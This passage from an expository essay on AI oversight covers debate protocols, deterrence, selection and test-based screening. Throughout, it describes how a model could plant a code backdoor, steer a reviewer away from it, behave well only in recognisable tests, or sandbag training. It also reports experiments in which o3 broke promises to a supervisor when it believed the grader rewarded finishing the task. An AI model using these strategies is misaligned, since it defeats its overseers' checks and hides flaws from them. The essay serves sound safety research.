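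This works well only if the conclusion is stable. A computation is $K$-Lipschitz if changing the probability of a yes by at most $\delta$ for every question changes the probability of its final result by less than $K\delta$. The number of human judgements grows as $K^2$. An average over many answers has a small $K$, because small errors in the answers cause a small error in the average. The even-or-odd question has a very large $K$. If each of the 10,000 answers has a one in 10,000 chance of coming out differently, the final report is right only about 57% of the time.

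The claim that none of 100 parts contains a backdoor is also unstable in this sense, because even rare wrong objections to good parts add up over 100 verdicts. Here $K$ is about 100, so the theorem guarantees no saving over checking everything. This is a worst-case result, and a reviewer doesn't need statistics to recognise an unmistakable backdoor. But for subtler flaws, on which reviewers disagree, the overseer could need many judgements. Even with $K = 1$, an overseer using the constants in the published protocol would collect about 20 million judgements to settle one objection. Those constants are there to prove how the number of judgements grows, not to estimate how many would be needed in practice, but they show that the number can be large even if it doesn't grow with $T$.

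The other drawback is that somebody has to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. This requirement defeats the factoring trick, since a proposer who claims that $N$ has no factors would have to write out about $10^{300}$ trial divisions. But it also rules out many honest arguments. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write down an argument that a layperson could check. A doctor who recognises a rare disease from experience may be right without being able to explain why.

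The same is probably true of capable models, which learn shortcuts from enormous amounts of data. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the doubly-efficient protocol and possible extensions, shows what is lost without recursion. Suppose a model's reasoning takes 1,000 steps and each would take another 1,000 to justify to a person, so the full argument has a million steps. With recursion, the model would write its 1,000 steps and expand only the one the rival attacks, for a total of 2,000. This saving disappears if the rival doesn't know which step to attack.

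The post also explores keeping the recursion by testing whether the proposer can answer the kind of question it relies on. In the factoring example, the rival could multiply two primes of its own and ask a fresh copy of the proposer whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. The rival knows the answer, so it can expose a bluff. This works only if the rival can create problems that look just like those in the debate and come with a hidden answer. The post gives a counterexample based on a cryptographic hash function, where producing even one problem together with its answer is hard. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits a later protocol, prover-estimator debate, with avoiding obfuscated arguments when the problem splits into sufficiently stable parts.

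### Choosing between two models

A rival can also help an overseer decide which of two models to use. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) imagine a researcher who wants to know which of two models better predicts how proteins interact. Checking any one prediction takes an expensive experiment. The researcher can get help from two competing provers, at least one of which is honest.

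In the simplest protocol, the researcher draws proteins at random, and both provers report what the two models predict and what the true answers are. If the reports conflict, the researcher checks one disputed item and from then on believes the prover that was right about it. One check is enough because only the dishonest prover ever makes a false report.

The number of proteins depends on how precise the comparison has to be. Suppose the researcher accepts a model whose error rate is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times that of the better model, plus $\eta$. Ignoring constant factors, the researcher draws

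$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{\eta}$$

proteins, and the provers find the true answer for $1+1/\varepsilon^2$ of those on which the models disagree. With $\varepsilon = 10\%$ and $\eta = 1\%$, this comes to 10,100 proteins and 101 experiments. The provers carry out the 101 experiments and the researcher carries out at most one.

Random draws stop working if both models are very accurate. If they disagree on only five of a billion possible inputs, a sample of 10,100 will almost certainly contain none of the five. Canetti and colleagues use halving to find such rare disagreements. One prover states how many there are in total and in each half of the inputs, and the other picks a half where the count is wrong. After 30 rounds, one input remains, and the researcher can check it. This lets the researcher draw a random disagreement and be sure that neither prover has influenced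 the draw.

The researcher still needs to check the truth only once. The chosen model's error rate is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the better model's, with no added $\eta$. For more general measures of error, the factor is $3+\varepsilon$. With a single prover, the researcher would need the true answer for almost every input to do comparably well.

The provers do most of the computation. If they know nothing about the models in advance, they may have to run both on every possible input, and the number of inputs doubles with each extra bit. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general protocol with this precision can avoid exponential work, assuming that certain standard problems are as hard as computer scientists believe. Running the models on a billion inputs may be feasible, but a code-reviewing model has far too many possible inputs. The provers can work efficiently in special cases,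 for example if they know that each model's answer depends on only a few input bits and know which bits those are.

An overseer using this method to choose between two code-reviewing models would also need a reliable way to settle the one disputed item. An experiment can settle a dispute about a protein, but a human expert might misjudge whether code contains a subtle backdoor. The overseer would then believe the dishonest prover about everything else.

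## The view that the proposer should choose, against odds set by its rival

A rival that is sure a program has a security hole but can't find it will probably lose an ordinary debate, because it has to name one part to challenge. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol without this requirement. The proposer still splits its claim into subclaims, but the rival, called the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each is to be true. The proposer then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim next.

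The untrusted model therefore chooses which part of its own work is scrutinized. Its reward comes from the estimator's errors, so it gains nothing by steering the debate away from a flaw unless the estimator's odds are wrong somewhere else.

### A bet with two sides

The estimator's probability $p$ works like the price of a ticket that pays 1 if a subclaim is true and nothing if it is false. A proposer whose own probability is higher than $p$ buys a ticket from the estimator, and one whose probability is lower sells the estimator a ticket. If the ticket pays $z$, the buyer gains $z-p$ and the seller gains $p-z$.

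This is divide-and-choose with the roles reversed. The estimator divides the bet into two sides by naming a price, and the proposer takes the side it prefers. The estimator loses whatever the proposer gains, so it does best with a price that makes neither side attractive. Buy-sell clauses in partnership agreements work the same way.

Suppose the proposer makes ten subclaims, of which one is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each a probability of 0.9. If the proposer picks one and bets that 0.9 is too low, it has a 0.9 chance of winning 0.1 and a 0.1 chance of losing 0.9, so it expects

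$$0.9\times 0.1-0.1\times 0.9=0.$$

A bet on "too high" also has an expected value of zero. If the estimator had given 0.99, the proposer could have bet "too high" and gained 0.09 on average. If it had given 0.8, a bet on "too low" would have gained 0.1 on average. The estimator can therefore break even without knowing where the flaw is, whereas the rival in an ordinary debate would have had to guess.

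Unlike half a program, one side of a bet can matter to a model, because developers can train both models on their winnings.

The estimator is safe only if it knows roughly what the proposer knows. If the proposer knows which subclaim is false, it can bet "too high" on that one and win 0.9 every time. If it would rather keep the flaw hidden, it can bet "too low" on a subclaim it knows to be true and be sure of winning 0.1. In Landeo and Spier's experiment, partners who had to name a price without knowing the company's value also did badly.

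### From the first answer to the human check

A separate probability for each subclaim isn't enough. If the ten subclaims were independent, each with probability 0.9, there would be a $0.9^{10}\approx 35\%$ chance that all ten are true, although both models assign that outcome zero probability because one subclaim is false. The estimator can avoid this inconsistency by giving conditional probabilities: 9/10 for the first subclaim, 8/9 for the second if the first is true, 7/8 for the third if the first two are true, and so on down to zero for the tenth if the first nine are true. Each subclaim still has an overall probability of 0.9, but the chance that all ten are true is zero.

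The full protocol works as follows.

1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is yes. A random source that neither model controls draws a yes or a no with that probability. The proposer gets a small payment if the draw matches its answer.
2. The proposer says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims.
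3. The estimator gives its probabilities for the subclaims, and the random source uses them to draw which are true and which are false. The current claim comes out true or false according to that draw, which settles the proposer's bet.
4. The proposer picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the models repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. In the last round, a person judges the current claim directly, and this verdict settles the final bet. A fresh copy of the proposer that hasn't seen the debate supplies the facts for the person to judge, so the proposer can't tailor them to the attack.

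Until the last round, the bets compare the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with what its new probabilities imply, and reward the proposer for finding contradictions between the two. Only the last bet depends on human judgement.

Let $k$ be the number of rounds still to come and $\hat p_k$ the estimator's probability for the current claim. Let $s_k$ be 1 if the proposer says "too low", $-1$ if it says "too high" and 0 if it says "about right", and let $m_k$ be 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 otherwise. The proposer's payment in that round is

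$$r_k=\rho^{-k}\,s_k\,(m_k-\hat p_k).$$

The number $\rho$ measures how delicate an argument can be under the protocol. Payments grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round, so the stakes are largest at the human check.

This growth protects an honest proposer from a lying estimator. Suppose eight of 12 studies find a drug effective, and the proposer claims that a majority do. The estimator gives this claim a probability of only 0.2. The proposer says "too low" and splits the claim into one subclaim per study.

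The estimator could now give honest odds for the studies. The main claim would then come out true, and the proposer would win 0.8 before weighting. Or the estimator could stay consistent by choosing odds under which the majority fails 80% of the time. The majority fails if two of the eight favourable studies fail, so if the estimator spreads the doubt evenly, each study has to fail in $0.8\times 2/8=20\%$ of draws. The proposer would win nothing in this round on average, but it could pick one of these studies, to which the estimator now assigns a probability of 0.8, and win 0.2 when a person confirms the finding. For this argument $\rho$ is 4, so the human check counts four times as much as the round before. The estimator therefore loses $0.8/4=0.2$ with the first option and the same amount with the second.

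The same thing happens over many rounds. Let $e_k$ be the estimator's error on the claim under examination with $k$ rounds to come, and suppose the proposer always picks the subclaim with the largest error. If an error of $e_{k-1}$ in the subclaims can shift the conclusion by at most $\rho e_{k-1}$, the proposer's expected winnings over a debate that starts at $k=d$ are at least

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d}\rho^{-k}\left(e_k-\rho e_{k-1}\right)+e_0=\rho^{-d}e_d.$$

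All the intermediate errors cancel. However the estimator spreads its lie over the rounds, it pays for the size of the original one.

### What the theorem guarantees

The protocol's main theorem has a completeness part, about honest proposers, and a soundness part, about dishonest ones.

Completeness requires the proposer to know the correct answer to the question and to every subclaim it makes. It also requires the proposer's argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities cause only small errors in the conclusion. If each condition holds for all but a fraction $\gamma$ of questions, an honest proposer can expect to earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on at least a fraction $1-2\gamma$ of them, however much computing power the estimator has.

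Soundness needs neither condition. For any strategy the proposer might use, there is an estimator that limits its average reward $R$ to

$$\mathbb{E}[R]\le\frac{\Pr[\text{the proposer's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a small margin that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. A proposer that always lies therefore earns at most $\eta$.

The size of this estimator is of order $q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round and $n$ is the length of the question. The size grows exponentially in $q$ because the estimator needs odds for each of the $2^q$ combinations of true and false subclaims.

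| Subclaims per round ($q$) | Combinations ($2^q$) | Factor in the estimator's cost ($2^{3q}$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 1,024 | About a billion |
| 100 | About $10^{30}$ | About $2\times 10^{90}$ |

A model can't get odds on all 100 parts of a code change at once. It could split the change into halves, quarters and so on, which takes seven levels, but each extra level divides the guaranteed reward for honesty by $\rho$.

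The proof constructs the estimator by repeated adjustment. It starts with equal odds for every combination and looks for a bet that the proposer would win on average. It shifts the odds against that bet, then looks for another, until no bet earns more than a tiny amount. The finished estimator may use the proposer's strategy at every step, so it can predict the proposer's bets. Nobody could carry out this construction in practice, because every adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good enough estimator of limited size exists, but developers would have to hope that training finds one.

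Together, the two parts imply that honesty is the proposer's best policy in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the proposer commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds as well as it can. An honest proposer earns about $1/\rho^{d+1}$. One that answers a fraction $w$ of questions wrongly earns at most $(1-w)/\rho^{d+1}+\eta$. With $\eta=\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$, lying earns less than honesty when $w$ is greater than $\varepsilon$. Under the theorem, which allows for imperfect training and exceptional questions, the proposer answers correctly with probability above $1-5\varepsilon$. The bound in the first version was $1-4\varepsilon$.

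These conditions are strict. With $\rho=4$, $d=2$ and $\varepsilon=1\%$, the proposer should be right on at least 95% of questions. But stability and knowledge of the answers can each fail on only a fraction $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1} = 0.01/64$ of questions, or about one in 6,400. The compute the estimator needs also includes a factor of $1/\eta^2$, or about 41 million.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. In this example, an honest proposer is guaranteed an average of only 1/64 per debate, while the last bet alone can win or lose almost 1. A single debate about a code change would therefore reveal little about whether the proposer told the truth. The protocol is much better suited to training. Its designers estimate that a useful training signal takes on the order of $\rho^d$ debates, compared with $q^d$ for ordinary recursive debate against a rival that has to guess.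 If every claim splits into 12 subclaims like those about the drug, two levels take about 16 debates instead of 144, ignoring constants.

### Honest arguments that are too delicate

In the theorem, a step in an argument is *$\rho$-stable* if, whenever no subclaim's probability is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the conclusion's probability is off by at most $\rho\varepsilon$. The original definition was stricter and required errors to shrink from the subclaims to the conclusion. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, an estimator that gives each subclaim 90% should give the main claim about 95%. Chen and colleagues' spot checks depend on a similar property, robustness, which limits how many answers can be wrong instead of how far their probabilities can be off.

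As in doubly-efficient debate, the claim that no part of a program contains a backdoor is unstable. With ten parts, $\rho$ is 10, which is as unstable as a step with ten subclaims can be.

An estimator can exploit such an argument when the proposer is honest. Suppose all ten parts are clean, but the estimator puts the chance that one of them has a backdoor at 80%. It can assign each part an 8% chance, which is consistent with that total. The proposer picks a part, a person confirms that it is clean, and the proposer wins 0.08. An equally large lie about the drug earned the proposer 0.2. If the estimator spreads the same doubt over 100 parts in two levels, the proposer wins only 0.008 on the final bet.

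For the 100-part change, training therefore needs about as many debates in the worst case as it would if the rival chose parts at random, because with two levels of ten, $\rho^d$ and $q^d$ are both 100.

Brown-Cohen and Irving say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, since a model gains nothing by lying even without it. The theorem supports this, but a model with a true, delicate argument may get so little reward for it that training doesn't teach the model to give the true answer. An overseer who needs an answer then has to get it another way.

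Voting can make some delicate arguments stable. If three independent pieces of evidence each have a 90% chance of being right, the majority is right with probability

$$0.9^3+3\times 0.9^2\times 0.1=0.972,$$

so the chance of error falls from 10% to 2.8%. The protocol's designers repeat such votes at every level of an argument, following a method that the mathematician John von Neumann devised for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. They prove that this produces a stable argument whenever there is enough independent evidence for the claims that people judge at the bottom. The amount needed rises quickly, because each level multiplies it. Even with only three copies per vote, five levels would take $3^5=243$ independent pieces of evidence for each original one.

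The theorem also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, and the protocol doesn't check this. If all three pieces rely on the same faulty measurement, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell if they were independent.

The other condition for completeness is that the proposer knows the answers. This rules out the shortcut of using algebra to rewrite a problem so that it always has plenty of independent evidence. Irving points out in the comments under the post that such rewriting is possible, but the proposer may have no idea how to answer the resulting questions.

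### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who had described the obfuscated arguments problem with Christiano, also replied in the comments. Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for recursive oversight. Barnes also called the accompanying paper's title, with its claim of avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading.

The objection is about completeness. An overseer can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. For Barnes, the difficulty had always been to do this without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. Barnes did not think the new protocol solved the original examples. Under the stability definition of the time, the protocol excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The revised definition admits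 these arguments, but with a $\rho$ so large that the protocol saves nothing on them.

One of Barnes's two remaining hopes was that obfuscation rarely matters in practice. It may be hard to construct an obfuscated argument for an arbitrary false claim, or honest debaters may usually have a short, stable argument. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in the OpenAI experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

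The second hope is a protocol that tests whether the debaters would know where to look for a flaw if an argument had one. It could accept the long proof of a primality test, in which mathematicians would soon find any error, but reject the claim that a 600-digit number has no factors. Barnes noted that even this protocol would miss anything a model knows but can't support with an argument people understand.

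Irving agreed with the objection and said the next step was to collect better evidence. Irving thought later experiments on debate had been too small to detect obfuscation. Barnes recommended using well-trained judges who study each debate closely, and testing whether they reach the right answer very reliably. Researchers who only look for a statistically significant gain over a baseline need many debates, which pushes them towards cheap and shallow ones.

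Jacob Pfau, a colleague of Irving's at the UK AI Security Institute, disagreed about how much had changed. Pfau argued that most people who worried about obfuscation had probably not realised that it need only threaten completeness, so the theorem should be significant news to them. Pfau also proposed a test of how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether it relies on some other theorem. The judge can't see the proof. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so the outcome depends on which proof is more natural. It is not clear what would count as independent evidence for that.

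Barnes has the stronger argument about code review. A dishonest model need not profit from hiding a flaw it can't find itself, which is useful to know. But the reviewer also needs honest models to be able to defend good code, and nobody has shown that they usually have stable arguments for it.

### When the proposer knows where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen and Irving illustrate obfuscation with a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but neither the reviewer nor the programmer knows where they are. The estimator can handle this case well.

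A deliberate backdoor is different, because the model that planted it knows where it is. Suppose the backdoor is in part 17 of the 100, and the estimator, knowing only that one part is bad, gives each part a 99% chance of being clean. The proposer can pick a part it knows is clean, bet "too low" and win 0.01 every time, while the human reviewer sees only clean code. With two levels of ten and $\rho=10$, the saboteur's reward is ten times the guaranteed reward for honesty, which is 1/1,000.

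The theorem prevents this by letting the estimator consult the proposer's strategy. If the proposer never bets on part 17, an estimator that can run the proposer many times could notice the pattern and adjust its odds. A commenter asked what happens if only the proposer knows where the flaw is, and Irving answered that both are supposed to have the same heuristics, as copies of one model would. Irving also thinks the estimator should be able to read the proposer's reasoning or context. If the proposer is a stronger or very different model, Irving expects it to find arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

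Mistakes by the human judge can also give the proposer an advantage. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, imagined judges who tend to believe claims with a positive tone and disbelieve those with a negative one. Because the proposer writes the subclaims and picks among them, it can steer the debate to claims on which this bias makes the judge contradict themselves. The estimator then loses money either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. Irving acknowledged that this is a big issue, but pointed out that it would remain even if people had time to judge every branch of the argument. A protocol that only speeds up human judgement will reproduce the systematic errors in that judgement, unless the protocol's designers find a way to make it resist some of them.

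### A safety case built on the protocol

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines what one might look like for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main risk it considers is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, does what would take a human one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

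The sketch makes four main claims.

1. Training has taught the models to play the debate game about as well as they can.
2. Models that play this well give correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low after deployment, because training continues.
4. The few remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch with prover-estimator debate in mind, before that protocol's designers had published it. Another protocol with the same properties would also work. The theorem would support the first claim by giving evidence that good strategies exist and don't take an unrealistic amount of computing power. It would support the second by showing that obfuscation is not a winning strategy.

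Several other parts are missing. Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence for stability blank because they are not yet sure how to support it. They expect the protocol to return no answer to questions without a stable argument, which is safe but not very useful if there are many such questions. The protocol also lacks cross-examination, so a proposer could exploit ambiguous wording as the dishonest debaters did in the OpenAI experiments. Buhl and colleagues hope a future protocol will combine this one with cross-examination.

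They also cannot reliably confirm that the models have learned to play as well as they can. A model might avoid trying certain good strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them. They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong argument for safety along these lines.

The fourth claim limits the argument to settings where the company can tolerate a few errors and correct the model through further training. Under the safety case, the company could run several debates on especially important outputs, such as the agent's final paper, and use an output only if it passes every one. This reduces the risk from random errors, but a flaw that fools the judge for a systematic reason may pass them all. The safety case is a poor fit for the 100-part code change, since a single backdoor could cause serious harm.

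Correct answers may not be enough either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that models can pursue hidden aims while following the rules and telling the truth, because the debate transcript can reveal information the overseer didn't want disclosed.

### The first attempt to train the models

The equilibrium theorem describes where training should end up, but does not establish whether it gets there. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they describe as the first full test of the protocol with trained language models. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The proposer argued that a particular answer was right, and both models could read the passage. More capable models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human judge and decided by majority vote over several checks.

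The proposer and the estimator both started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Guan and Hou trained them for up to 100 rounds. In each round, they ran debates and adjusted the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared gap between its probability and the truth. A Brier score of zero is perfect, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. Every fifth round, they also used reinforcement learning to reward the proposer for finding the estimator's errors and for splitting claims in ways that led to correct answers.

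Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely differed from the original model's. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the 8-billion version took four days to train. In a sample debate from the 3-billion model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level.

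Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way language models learn, not just to the small size of their models. Their evidence for this is weak because they tried only short debates with models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they list the lack of computing power among their limitations. An experiment in which the proposer can't split a claim sensibly isn't a fair test of the incentives.

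The experiment also departed from the protocol in how it trained the estimator. In the theorem, the estimator loses whatever the proposer wins, so it only needs to correct errors that the proposer can exploit. Guan and Hou instead trained it to match the truth on every subclaim, which is harder and requires a judge who can supply the true answers. They also did not include deliberately hidden flaws, so the results don't show whether the protocol defeats obfuscation. Guan and Hou don't regard their results as a refutation. They suggest first training the estimator on a fixed set of well-formed subclaims until its probabilities are reliable, and testing it against hidden flaws only once the two models can learn together.

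## Whether the model fears being caught and can foresee the check

A reviewer who reads ten random parts of a 100-part code change will usually miss a single backdoor. The review may still protect the company if the risk of getting caught deters the model from planting one. Whether it does depends on what the model would lose if caught and whether it can predict which parts the reviewer will read.

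### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose cheating gains the model $g$ if nobody notices, the check catches a cheat with probability $p$, and getting caught costs the model $F$. Cheating then earns $(1-p)g-pF$ on average. If honest work earns zero on the same scale, cheating doesn't pay when

$$pF\ge(1-p)g,\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{F}{g}\ge\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The deterrence factor of a cryptographic protocol gives a safe value for $p$, the probability that cheating is caught. If only one part is bad, the reviewer catches it with probability 0.1, so the penalty must be at least nine times the gain to deter cheating.

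| Chance of getting caught | Smallest penalty that deters, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.11 |

If the model keeps its gain even after getting caught, as it might when an auditor reviews last month's work, the penalty must be at least $g/p$. At $p=0.1$ that is ten times the gain.

The overseer can't just raise the penalty until the condition holds, because reviewers sometimes object to good work. A reviewer who wrongly objects to 2% of good parts and reads ten parts of each change will reject about 18% of flawless changes. With a penalty of $9g$, an honest model would lose about $1.6g$ per change on average, which is more than a successful cheat would gain.

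The overseer also can't check whether the condition holds. It can estimate $p$, but $g$ and $F$ depend on what the model wants.

### What a model could lose

A model that gets caught might receive a low reward in training, or its developers might retrain or replace it. Whether any of these outcomes is bad for the model depends on its aims.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes models that seek the approval of a *grader*, meaning whatever scores their work, including a monitor that watches them in use. A terminal reward-seeker wants approval for its own sake, so it loses something whenever the reviewer rejects its work. An instrumental reward-seeker wants approval only to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. If an instrumental reward-seeker expects the company to replace it next month anyway, the threat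 of replacement hardly matters to it.

$F$ is also limited, because the company can't take away more than the model has to lose. That may be enough to deter a model from skipping a few tests. But a backdoor that gave the model lasting control of the company's servers could be worth more to it than everything the company could take away, and at $p=0.1$ the penalty would have to be nine times the backdoor's value to deter the model.

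### Deterrence and selection

Checks can also reduce future cheating by a model that doesn't fear them, because developers can train the model on the cases they catch. This is *selection*. In *deterrence*, by contrast, the model doesn't cheat because it foresees a penalty and wants to avoid it.

Selection has the advantage that developers set the rewards. Suppose training pays 1 for work that passes, 0 for honest work that fails and $-F$ for a cheat that the reviewer catches. If honest attempts pass with probability $h$, training favours honesty when

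$$h\ge(1-p)-pF.$$

With $p=0.1$, losing the reward is enough to deter a model that can do the task honestly 95% of the time from cheating. At 60%, the additional penalty must be three times the reward for passing, and at 20% it must be seven times. Developers who train a model on tasks it can't yet do are therefore likely to teach it to cheat unless they catch most cheating or punish it heavily.

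Training also penalises only the cheating that reviewers catch. If they catch one kind of cheat 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, training with a penalty of ten times the gain will discourage the first kind but still reward the second on average.

A model that gets caught may become more honest, or it may only learn that graders penalise this behaviour in this setting. Højmark and colleagues point out that training can't distinguish these outcomes as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, because both kinds of model then behave identically. They cite an earlier experiment in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

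### Low stakes and high stakes

Selection takes time, because developers have to catch some cheating before they can train against it. If they catch each cheat with probability $p$, an average of $(1-p)/p$ get through before the first catch, which is the same ratio as in the deterrence condition. At $p=0.1$, that is nine. If training needs 100 caught examples to change the model's behaviour, about 900 others will have gone unnoticed.

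Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) roughly splits the alignment problem into low-stakes alignment and handling catastrophes. In a low-stakes setting, a few of the model's decisions never matter much, and only a large number together can do serious harm. Developers can keep sampling the model's recent decisions and training on what they find. They don't need to worry much about how the model will behave in new situations, because they can correct it as those situations arise.

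Christiano treats low stakes as an easier problem to solve first, and doesn't assume that real deployments are low-stakes. Even low-stakes settings could be very risky. For example, if reviewers consistently fail to recognise one kind of small flaw, training will never correct it, and thousands of these flaws could add up to serious harm.

Selection fails against a single irreversible act because the correction comes too late. The reviewer misses the first backdoor nine times in ten, and the model may need only one. Such an act is also much harder to deter, because the gain is as large as it will ever be and the model may never be penalized if it ends up controlling the servers that run the checks. Even a review before release stops only the backdoors that the reviewer finds.

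### Training can make models side with the grader

Nobody can measure $F$ directly, but Højmark and colleagues measured how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, with a different set for each copy. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The documents didn't describe how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't imitate an example.

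In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing a coding task. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
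|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was also much more sensitive to the grader's preferences in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports. The model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and company leaders as training went on, even on harmless coding style choices such as single or double quotation marks. This trend was clear on average across 14 coding tests, but weaker or uncertain in some.

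Training a model to exploit flaws in its tests seems to strengthen the effect. In one style test, changing the grader's stated preference shifted the behaviour of the open model gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for a version trained to exploit its tests. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 and 15 points.

These results are encouraging for deterrence in one respect, because a late model that expected the grader to reward honesty usually kept its promise. But its honesty seems to have depended on what it believed about the grader, so it may not last if the model concludes that nobody is checking. The experiments also don't distinguish terminal from instrumental reward-seeking, so they provide little evidence about whether a model would give up a very large gain to keep the grader's approval. They cover coding tasks and models without safety training,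 so the effect may be weaker in models that companies release.

### Tests that the model can't recognise

Deterrence depends on the model's own estimate of $p$. A penalty of nine times the gain deters cheating only where the model thinks it has at least a 10% chance of being caught. Suppose a clue lets the model divide its work into two halves, one with a 15% chance of being caught and the other with a 5% chance. The average is still 10%, but the penalty would have to be 19 times the gain to deter cheating in the second half.

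Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study a company that can't punish a model and can only decide whether to deploy it. The company first gives the model $N$ tests that imitate the real task. Once deployed, a misaligned model gains $R$ if it behaves badly and loses 1 if it behaves well. It gets nothing if the company doesn't deploy it. If the model can tell the tests from the real task, it behaves well in every test and badly once deployed, so the tests don't help the company decide.

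Now suppose the company erases the model's memory after each test and makes the tests look exactly like the real task. The model can't tell where it is, so it has to behave well with the same probability $\gamma$ every time. If the company deploys it only after $N$ good results, its expected payoff is

$$\gamma^N\big[(1-\gamma)R-\gamma\big].$$

If it always behaves well, it gets deployed but loses 1. If it always behaves badly, the company never deploys it. Its best choice is

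$$\gamma^*=\frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{R}{R+1},$$

which is always below 1, so every test has some chance of exposing it.

| Gain from bad behaviour ($R$) | Chance of passing 10 tests | Chance of passing 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | Practically zero |
| 9 | 13% | 0.001% |
| 99 | 35% | 14% |

The last row is the most worrying because the model with the most to gain is the hardest to catch. If it faces 100 tests, it behaves well 98% of the time. More tests will eventually expose it, but the company may need hundreds.

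A company that can tolerate some bad behaviour can instead promise to deploy any model that behaves well in at least a set share of its tests, slightly below $R/(R+1)$. With very many tests, a misaligned model for which $R=99$ then behaves well about 99% of the time, including after deployment. This could be worthwhile for low-stakes work. If the promise isn't binding, the company can still use the tests to screen out misaligned models, but can't do better than deploying only aligned ones.

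The company could also keep the model uncertain without erasing its memory, by drawing the number of tests at random. Even a model that remembers every test then doesn't know whether the next job is real. But the company has to be willing to deploy a model it has barely tested if the number drawn is small. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen prove that if the company can't commit to this, the tests don't help at all.

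The model may also notice some difference between tests and real work. Screening still works with enough tests if every clue the model might see in real work also appears in tests with at least some fixed probability, but rare clues can require many tests. If a clue appears in one test in 1,000 and the model behaves badly half the time when it sees it, the company needs about 6,000 tests for a 95% chance of catching the model. If some clue appears only in real work, the guarantee fails, because the model can behave well until it sees that clue.

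### Limiting what the model knows

An overseer can also limit the harm a model could do, without trying to discover its aims or deter it. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) consider an AI that decides which patients get a treatment. The designer doesn't know whether the AI is aligned, but can restrict the information it sees and fix the share of patients it treats.

Suppose a treatment helps 20% of a group and harms the rest, with each treated patient scoring $+1$ if helped and $-1$ if harmed. If the AI can see exactly who will benefit and must treat 20% of the group, the average score per person is $+0.2$ with an aligned AI and $-0.2$ with a hostile one. The designer could withhold some data so that the AI can still identify patients who are certain to benefit but can't find any whose chance is below 10%. If the AI must then treat one ninth of the group, the average score is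 about $+0.11$ at best and $-0.09$ at worst. These changes reduce the possible harm by more than the possible benefit.

This is why Fudenberg and Liang recommend one-sided restrictions. When a treatment is unlikely to help, the AI should be free to use conclusive evidence that a particular patient will benefit, but the designer may want to limit evidence that the treatment will cause harm.

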